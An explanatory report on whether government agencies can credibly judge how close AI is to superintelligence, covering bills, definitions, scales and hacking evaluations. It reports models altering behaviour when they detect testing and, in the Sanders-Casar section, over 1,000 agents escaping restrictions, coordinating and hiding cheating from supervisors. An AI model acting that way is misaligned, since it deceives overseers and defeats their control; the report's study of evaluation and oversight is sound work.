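# Can a government agency credibly assess how close an AI system is to superintelligence?

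## The question and its basic concepts

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about when or whether anyone will build it, but some laws and bills now ask a public body to judge whether an AI system is approaching that level. The agency has to measure how close a system is to something still hypothetical, and most of the evidence belongs to the companies it is judging.

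Suppose a law requires a company to get a licence before it trains a system close to superintelligence, and a regulator has to decide when the law applies. The company's engineers know how they built their newest model, how it scored on tests no outsider has seen, and what they plan to build next. The regulator knows what the company has published, plus whatever it can persuade or compel the company to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists this information asymmetry among the main obstacles for governments. Developers' knowledge of their products remains largely proprietary, it says, and commercial considerations often make sharing difficult. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may have to decide before the evidence is clear, because the technology changes quickly while evidence about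 its risks emerges slowly.

Three public bodies come closest to doing this job. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, tests commercial AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's research and testing body for the most capable models. The AI Office, inside the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

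### What an agency would be looking at

In AI, a model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces text, code or some other output. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The frontier models of 2024 no longer qualify, because they are far less capable than today's best models.

A model contains an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set by training the model. During training, software runs the model on vast amounts of data or practice tasks, measures how far the output falls short of the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this step for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model answers each request for a tiny fraction of what the training cost.

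A rule that applies only when a company releases a model takes effect after the capability exists. Training also does not fully determine how capable a system is, because the same weights perform better with more computing time per question, a search engine, or better instructions. A test result therefore describes a model together with a particular set-up. Someone may find a better set-up six months later and get a higher result without any new training.

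Much of the current work on set-ups goes into agents. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. A person gives it a goal, the model's output specifies an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that companies now deploy many of their models this way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). An agent can work for hours on one task, which makes it slower and more expensive to test than a model that answers exam questions.

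Internal models are those a company has built and may be using but has not released. Some delay before release is routine, since the company has to test the model, add safeguards and find the computing power to serve customers. Sometimes a company never releases the model at all. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) mentions in passing that OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model in September 2026 over safety concerns. A company can still use an unreleased model for its own engineering, including work on the next model. Public rankings therefore lag the frontier by an unknown number of months, and the unreleased model is usually the more relevant one for judging how close AI is to superintelligence.

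### Capability, distance and time

People who ask how close an AI system is to superintelligence may want to know what the system can do now, how far that is from superintelligence, or how soon the gap might close. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Present capability is the easiest to assess, and it is what safety regulators in other industries normally measure. Burke's report compares this with car testing, in which the US road safety agency crashes vehicles carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. The engineers measure what happens in a particular car at a particular speed, and nobody asks them to estimate how far that car is from a vehicle that no one has built.

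Measuring how close an AI system is to superintelligence requires a scale with a defined end point. Suppose a system outperforms every living mathematician but cannot manage a six-month project. Whether it is halfway to superintelligence or most of the way there depends on how much weight project management gets relative to mathematics, and on whether the missing skill is a minor engineering problem or the hardest part of building superintelligence. Test scores alone do not determine either.

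The time left until superintelligence depends on both the size of the remaining gap in ability and the speed of progress, which can change. Even a small gap could last for decades if no known method can produce the missing ability. Progress could also speed up enough to close a large gap quickly if AI systems take over much of the work of AI research and each generation helps build the next.

The information a government needs depends on the decision it faces. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a particular model mostly needs to know what the model can do. A government considering a treaty that will take five years to negotiate needs to know when superintelligence might arrive, and may care little about any single model. Agencies have tools for measuring present capability, so a legislature that asks how far away superintelligence is, or when it might arrive, will tend to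 get a report on present capability and may mistake it for an answer to its question.

### "Super Intelligence" as a US government term

US federal documents now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, a term almost identical to "superintelligence", for what they used to call "artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump directed federal departments and agencies to make the change on 29 September 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had argued at the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then asked his social media followers to choose between two names, and "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On the day of the signing he called the technology "extreme intelligence", according to IANS's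 *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

Under the order, SI covers whatever US law already counts as AI, so a system needs no greater capability to qualify. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet human-defined objectives. That would include software that recommends films. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that the order changes federal terminology, but the scope of existing law stays the same unless Congress amends it.

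Congress might adopt a legal definition of SI. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November 2026) to draft one and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. If lawmakers adopted a definition that still covered all AI, any later statute about superintelligence in the older sense would have to define the term differently.

CAISSI's name comes from this change of vocabulary. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the centre's tasks on the official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include voluntary standards, agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Those evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical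 weapons. None of the listed tasks is to assess how close any system is to superintelligence. The closest is to assess American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, but that means ranking countries and their systems against each other, which doesn't require knowing where the best humans stand.

The older remit did not include such a task either. A NIST (2026) presentation from March, six months before the order, listed five focus areas for the centre: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

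The centre's recent documents are easy to misread for the same reason. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027, concerns the extra ability people gain by using AI. It has "SI" in its title because all federal documents about AI are now supposed to use that term.

Usage is inconsistent. Giella found both terms side by side on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve SI for a model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence", which depends on someone being able to tell how close a model is. Spelling helps a little to distinguish the order's term from the older one, because the industry typically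 writes the older term as one word and the order uses two capitalised words. Journalists do not follow this distinction consistently.

### Five conditions for a credible assessment

An assessment is credible when people with opposite interests in the answer all have good reason to rely on it. Credibility requires at least five things.

1. It measures the right thing. Tests for help with weapons or hacking are valuable, but they are tests of particular dangers. A developer could strip a model of its knowledge of pathogens and leave its general reasoning almost untouched. The model would look safer on a biological test and be about as close to superintelligence as before.

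2. It rests on enough access. Typing questions into a finished product is the weakest form. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. (Researchers call this evaluation awareness.) An agency that wants to rule it out may need the model's internal workings, its training history and records of how the company's own staff use it.

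3. The people who make it are independent of anyone with a stake in the answer. Companies have an obvious stake. Governments have one too: Trump told reporters, in the remarks that IANS covered, that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way. CAISSI's own task list includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, which is a promoter's job as much as an examiner's.

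4. It arrives in time. How early is early enough depends on the remedy. A government can block a release in days if it has the power, whereas new legislation takes months at best and a treaty takes years.

5. It leaves a record that others can score. "Superintelligence may be approaching" can never turn out wrong. "We put 30% on an AI system doing a specified year-long research project unaided by the end of 2028" can, at least as one of many such forecasts. Superintelligence itself will arrive once or not at all, so an agency cannot build up a track record on the main event. It would have to earn trust on smaller predictions along the way, and it would have to publish them.

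These conditions conflict. An agency that depends on voluntary agreements needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access, which makes it harder to stay independent. Broad testing takes time, and a company may release a frontier model's successor before the testers finish.

### False alarm and missed warning

An agency can err by announcing that superintelligence is near when it is not, or by reassuring people when it is. A false alarm first harms the company whose system is delayed, which loses months of work and revenue. It also harms people who would have benefited from the system, and the country if rivals carry on. Fewer people will then believe the agency's next warning. A missed warning harms the general public, including people in countries that had no part in the decision, and some of that harm may be irreversible.

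In ordinary years, the agency probably faces more pressure to stay quiet than to issue a warning. A company that loses money to a false alarm knows it at once and has lawyers to contest it, while the people a missed warning would hurt are scattered and do not yet know they are at risk. An official might still prefer to warn, for fear of being the one who missed a catastrophe.

Simple arithmetic separates the factual part of the decision to warn from the political part. Let *p* be the probability that the system is close, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed warning, and assume that a correct warning averts the harm. Warning then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and silence has an expected loss of *p* × *M*. Warning has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 10% if the loss from a missed warning is nine times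 the loss from a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times.

Two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to issue a warning. Jason Blazakis describes the opposing camps in an article for Talking Points Memo. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in science and prosperity, which makes *F* large because delay would postpone those gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence before anyone can control it could end in human extinction, which makes *M* so large that even a small *p* justifies a warning. Testing a model will not settle this dispute. An agency can estimate *p*, but elected politicians should decide how to weigh *F* against *M*. An agency that publishes only a verdict of "close" or "not close" makes that decision for them.

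If the agency should warn at a probability as low as 1%, it has to distinguish half a percent from two percent, and it is doubtful that any available evidence is precise enough for that. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises public institutions neither to dismiss harms because the data are incomplete nor to claim more certainty than they have. That advice concerns harms already under way, such as fraud, where investigators have cases to count. There are no cases of superintelligence yet. Moving the threshold only trades missed warnings for false alarms, or the reverse, so reducing both requires better evidence.

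## Definitions of superintelligence in law and research

Congress has directed a group of Pentagon officials to study how AI might reach human level, and members have introduced at least two bills that explicitly address superintelligence. These texts use different definitions or none. An agency could therefore assess the same system honestly under two of these definitions and reach opposite conclusions.

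### Two bills about superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill, available in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws and bills, would create a Department of Energy programme to test models whose training compute exceeds a very high threshold. Among other duties, the programme would help Congress determine "the potential for controlled AI systems to reach artificial superintelligence", exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. It would also draft options for government control, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

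The Energy Secretary would also owe Congress a plan within 360 days of enactment, with updates at least once a year until the programme expires after seven years. The plan would have to evaluate the potential of tested systems to "approach artificial superintelligence". The bill contains no definition of "approach". It does define superintelligence, as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

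1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The word "all" makes the definition hard to satisfy, but hedges such as "potentially" and "plausibly" make it easier. An official could use those hedges to argue that a system is superintelligent, or dispute the meaning of "effectively" to avoid declaring it so.

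The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and the bill tracker Legisletter (2025) lists no action since. A summary of another bill, from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, which would also collect data on loss of control and weaponisation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. They at first released only a summary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* treats a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment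 of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The wording seems to have changed by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the first part as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down’’* (2026) also has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". If these paraphrases are accurate, the sponsors dropped "match" and replaced "a broad range" with "most" in under three weeks. Both changes raise the threshold, which would matter a great deal to a company that had just trained a model as good as people at many things.

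The bill has a second category for systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on how severely the bill would treat such systems. Roll Call describes a ban on them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, with "destruction" reserved for superintelligence. The difference matters to an agency because a criminal offence needs a more precise definition than a warning sign does.

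The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. The Associated Press judged, before November's midterm elections, that it faced long odds.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The mandate that did become law concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual tasks. It is in the annual defence authorisation act, enacted on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The law told the defence secretary to set up an AI futures steering committee by 1 April 2026, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also analyse forecasts of the technologies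 that might lead to AGI and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

The law defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", not AGI. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a very similar committee in July 2025, and his bill, *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress enacted the committee without that definition. Hawley and Blumenthal's September bill uses almost the same phrase as the second of its three characteristics of superintelligence.

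Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June that showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or whether it had met. The Pentagon has no duty to announce either, so the lack of material is weak evidence of inaction. But the law provides no dedicated staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies the requirement and leave the harder disagreements for later.

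Members of Congress have tried to make the question more specific. In a March 2026 letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks asked how the United States would detect that China was close to "rapid capability amplification", in which AI systems speed up AI research. This is narrower than AGI and probably easier to detect, because it is a particular process that requires people, computers and a budget. In June, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would have the Pentagon keep its own definitions of "tiers" of AGI. The amendment defines AGI as matching or exceeding human *expert* performance across a wide variety of domains, including weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement, which is a much higher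 standard than Rounds's definition of the same term.

### What researchers mean by it

Many researchers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In a 1998 paper, he had specified that the comparison was with the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom also pointed out that a system could be superintelligent because it thinks better than people, because it thinks equally well but much faster, or because it combines a vast number of lesser minds. An agency that tests one copy of a model on one task at a time, without timing it, could miss the last two.

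*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a test than Bostrom's definition, which was not meant as one. It sorts systems by how well they perform and how widely. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The paper calls a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging and, in a separate column for narrow systems, the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman. A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, but the paper does not list the tasks or define "most." It also treats autonomy separately, as a matter of how people deploy a system, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal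 made it a condition of superintelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and the tests are adapted for AI models. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine-tenths for general knowledge, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

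The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The nine five-level scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, object handling, and robotics. Level 5 means full human equivalence. The OECD's experts put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on each scale. Those ratings are now badly out of date, because developers have since replaced the models behind them several times. The format is still useful to officials, partly because the OECD kept the nine ratings separate.

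For an agency asked about superintelligence, the upper limit of each scale matters more than the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult, and the OECD's ends at human equivalence. A system that gets full marks on either is something like AGI, and neither scale can measure any further progress. Morris and colleagues include a level for superintelligence, but they leave the hard part, deciding what to test, to others.

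### One model under nine definitions

The verdicts in this table are for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. It can answer questions and write code across most academic subjects, and it can run as an agent. We assume that its weights are fixed, so anything it learns on one job must be kept in notes that software feeds back to it on the next. The verdicts come from a plain reading of each definition, and proper testing might change some of them.

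| Definition | What it defines | Verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | No | It would have to be far ahead of people in virtually every domain |
| Morris and colleagues | Superintelligence (top level) | No, perhaps Competent or Expert | The choice of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI | No | Long-term memory, if notes do not count |
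| OECD | Human equivalence | No | A model alone cannot handle objects |
| S. 2604 | AGI | Probably yes | "Potential" to match people on most tasks |
| Harrigan's amendment | AGI | Unclear | Tests against experts in weapons, hacking and self-improvement |
| S. 2938 | Superintelligence | Arguable | Self-modification that "could plausibly" escape control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Superintelligence | Probably yes | Whether "human" means an ordinary adult |
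| Sanders-Casar bill, as Stan describes it | Superintelligence | Arguable | Which humans, and which tasks make up "most" |

So the same model is plausibly an illegal superintelligence under the sponsors' summary but falls short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, although AGI is supposed to be the lower bar. Both readings are defensible. The model can do a broad range of tasks, as the summary requires, but because its weights are fixed, it lacks one of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

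A company and a regulator would probably disagree about the notes. An agent with a well-organised folder of notes can behave a lot like one that remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a missing ability. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, however, a system counts if someone can easily modify it to qualify, and adding a folder of notes is easy. Without this clause, a developer could leave out one easily added component and stay legal. But the clause also makes it very hard for the agency to conclude that a system doesn't qualify, because it would have to be confident that no easy modification would change that, including ones nobody has tried.

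### Has AI already met the legal test?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the Sanders-Casar bill would ban. This seems right, given the wording of the summary. The average adult can't translate Finnish, write a database query or find the loophole in a contract. A current model can do all of these to some standard, along with hundreds of other things the average adult never learned. If "human cognitive performance" means the average adult's performance, then AI has matched or exceeded it across a broad range of tasks, and arguably did so a few years ago.

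The objection gets weaker as the humans used for comparison get more skilled. Suppose an agency draws up 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult on 90 of them, the typical specialist on 60 and the best specialist on 15. The model meets a "broad range" standard against the average adult and the typical specialist, and maybe even against the best specialist. It meets a "most" standard against the first two but clearly fails it against the best specialist. The bills use the word "human" without specifying which of these comparisons applies. The test results are the same in every case, so more testing can't settle whether the model meets the definition.

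An agency can also skew the result, deliberately or not, by how it lists the tasks. If it counts "programming" as one task, it will get a different share than if it counts each of twenty programming languages separately, and there is no agreed list of intellectual tasks. A legislature could fix much of this by naming the comparison group and ordering the agency to publish its task list before testing starts, but neither bill's definition does so.

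Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill could reply that the precursor list avoids the whole problem. An agency can check whether a model helps people design weapons without having any view about human cognition in general. This is an advantage, particularly over the second half of the superintelligence definition, which concerns the ability to disempower humanity. No one can test that ability experimentally, so an agency would have to infer it from smaller abilities anyway.

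But the objection that existing systems already meet the definition applies to the precursors sooner than to the main definition. The sponsors' case for the bill rests on incidents in which existing systems did worrying things. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On most readings, this counts as deceiving humans. An agent that rewrites its own instruction file has in some sense modified itself by changing its functions. The precursor of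 helping someone design a chemical weapon is also easy to meet if any help counts, since even a chemistry textbook gives some.

The sponsors might answer that precursors are supposed to come first, and that finding them now is the reason for the bill. That is a fair argument for acting, but it does not help much with measuring closeness. An agency cannot tell whether superintelligence is two years off or thirty from a trait that appears in ordinary commercial models and may have been there for years.

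The items on the precursor list are easy to make measurable. "Helps people design biological weapons" can become a stated increase in the success rate of trained biologists on a specified task, compared with similar people who have only a search engine. "Deceives humans" can become a rate of false reports across a fixed set of jobs. Making "match or exceed human performance across most domains" measurable is harder because it requires writing the entire task list and choosing the humans for comparison, which is most of the work of defining superintelligence.

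### Why "how close" needs more than a ranking

Even with a perfect definition of superintelligence, an agency could only tell whether a system meets it. To judge that a system is close, the agency also needs a scale on which equal differences represent equal changes, as on a thermometer, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

Morris and colleagues' levels rank systems but don't measure the distance between them. Developers might take six months to move a system from the 50th percentile of skilled adults to the 90th, then six weeks or ten years to move it from the 99th to beyond everyone. A percentile is the share of people a system outperforms, which has no fixed relation to how hard the remaining work is. The OECD's five levels have the same limitation, because the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

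Even a percentage score depends on how abilities are weighted. GPT-5's 57% comes from giving ten abilities equal weight. If memory storage counted for 30%, on the grounds that researchers need to learn on the job, and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, the same answers would score about 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up 60%, and the other seven abilities shared 40%, those answers would score 74%. If real work needs all ten abilities at once, it makes more sense to multiply the scores than to add them, and a single zero would then make the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking at the profile of individual scores alongside the total for this kind of reason, and note that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

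A single number describes ability well when anyone who can do the harder tasks can also do the easier ones. A child who can do long division can nearly always add, so a teacher who knows how far a pupil has got in the textbook knows roughly what the pupil can do. Psychologists call a set of tasks with this property a Guttman scale. People who do well in one subject also tend to do well in others, which is a large part of why a single IQ score has predictive value. AI models fit this pattern badly. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and GPT-5 combined full marks in mathematics with no lasting memory, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. An agency that knows a model can do something very hard for humans can therefore infer surprisingly little about which easy things it can't do.

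Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, so an index can rank models against each other reasonably well. But the ability still missing for superintelligence is often one on which all models are weak, and an index that compares models with each other will barely reflect that weakness.

### Thresholds as an alternative

An agency could publish a list of perhaps fifteen thresholds in place of a single number. Each would be an achievement specific enough for a stranger to check. One might be that a system learns an unfamiliar office job over a month as well as a new graduate does. Another might be that it completes a specified year-long research project unaided, to a standard that leading scientists in the field cannot beat. The agency would then report which thresholds any system had passed, and under what conditions. It would not have to decide how to weigh abilities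 such as memory and mathematics against each other. Congress could attach a different consequence to each threshold, and forecasters could estimate the probability that each will be passed.

Harrigan's proposed tiers are a step in this direction because they would describe the capabilities that matter most for national security. S. 2938 already contains a similar list, but of incidents rather than achievements. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system subverting a shutdown mechanism, which is serious and fairly easy to recognise. But it also includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which a lot of ordinary faulty software does. Systems would cross a threshold that low so often that officials would learn to ignore it.

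A threshold defined by a list of tasks covers only what its writers thought of, and developers can train for the tasks on it. The fraction of tasks passed is also easy to mistake for a measure of progress. A system that has passed thirteen of fifteen is not 87% of the way to superintelligence, because the next model might pass the last two, or they might take another twenty years. An agency with a good list could state exactly which tasks remained, but it would need other evidence to estimate how long they would take.

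## Capability tests and dangerous-capability evaluations

A list of thresholds is only useful if someone can test whether a system has passed them. AISI and CAISI already test frontier models, mostly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can perform a specific harmful or high-stakes task, such as breaking into a company's network. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems in areas including hacking, chemistry, biology and working without human help. AISI did not design these tests to measure closeness to superintelligence, but an agency that took on that harder question would probably start with the same methods and run into the same problems.

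### One evaluation from start to finish

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and nobody can withdraw it. AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability, and CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July.

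An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what AI would add. Here the concern was an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and tells an AI agent to take over the rest. A model that could only explain hacking techniques would rightly do badly on a test of this threat.

The evaluators then need tasks that resemble the threat. AISI and CAISI used a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. This one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sub-networks and a planted chain of weaknesses that takes 32 steps to follow. The agencies also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to develop a working attack for each flaw and gets partial credit for milestones.

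A human baseline makes the scores easier to interpret. The two agencies say a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Such figures are often estimates. For its separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take.

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. To do this, the testers ran Kimi K3 as an agent and gave it ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (chunks of text, often short words or parts of longer ones). They tested the American models in the comparison with safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

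Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with public weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never ran the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

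This evaluation had no threshold, meaning a score or achievement that triggers a decision. The agencies only compared Kimi K3 with other models. Developers set their own thresholds. The top tier in OpenAI's safety framework is called "Critical". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that one of the tier's criteria for hacking is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. Later government tests by AISI supported OpenAI's conclusion that two of its models had reached this tier, but OpenAI had defined the tier itself.

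The last step is to infer risk from the score. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that the test range was easier than a real network because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built attack route. To estimate harm from this result, an agency would have to know how well real companies defend themselves and how many attackers would choose this model over another. The success rate is uncertain too, since one success in ten attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

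### Why a failed test proves little

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes an attack in a fair test can carry out that attack, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed in one set-up and a limited number of attempts.

Testers can miss an ability by chance alone. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and testers who stop there might report that it can't do the task. An attacker can keep trying, and even with a 1% success rate, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

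To measure how much the set-up matters, AISI researchers spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. The model's weights stayed the same, but its success rate on AISI's hacking tasks rose nearly 10 percentage points above the rate with AISI's previous best scaffold. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. This was one model in one field, and the gain from two weeks' work is weak evidence of what two months would add. AISI found a larger effect on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs. In late 2024, the best scaffolds there raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal set-up, though that gap later shrank.

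Results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that the institute caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that recent models would probably do better with more.

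A newer version of the same model can also get a different result. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later one solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An agency that had tested only the earlier version would have had an outdated result for a model with the same name.

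Test results set a lower bound on what a system can do, so strong results can support a warning that it is close to superintelligence. To conclude from weak results that it is not close, an agency must show that it tried about as hard to draw out the system's capabilities as the developer or a determined user would. This requires substantial resources. AISI acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on particular tasks), does not give them as much computing time as possible, and does not always build a scaffold for each one.

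### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. The best model scored 8% on the full set in early 2025 (Phan et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Less than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's model could use tools, which probably accounts for part of the rise. Models can still improve on the exam, but by less than the remaining 25.8 percentage points if any of its official answers are wrong.

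This speed is fairly typical. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. AI models drafted the report, and human researchers checked and revised it.

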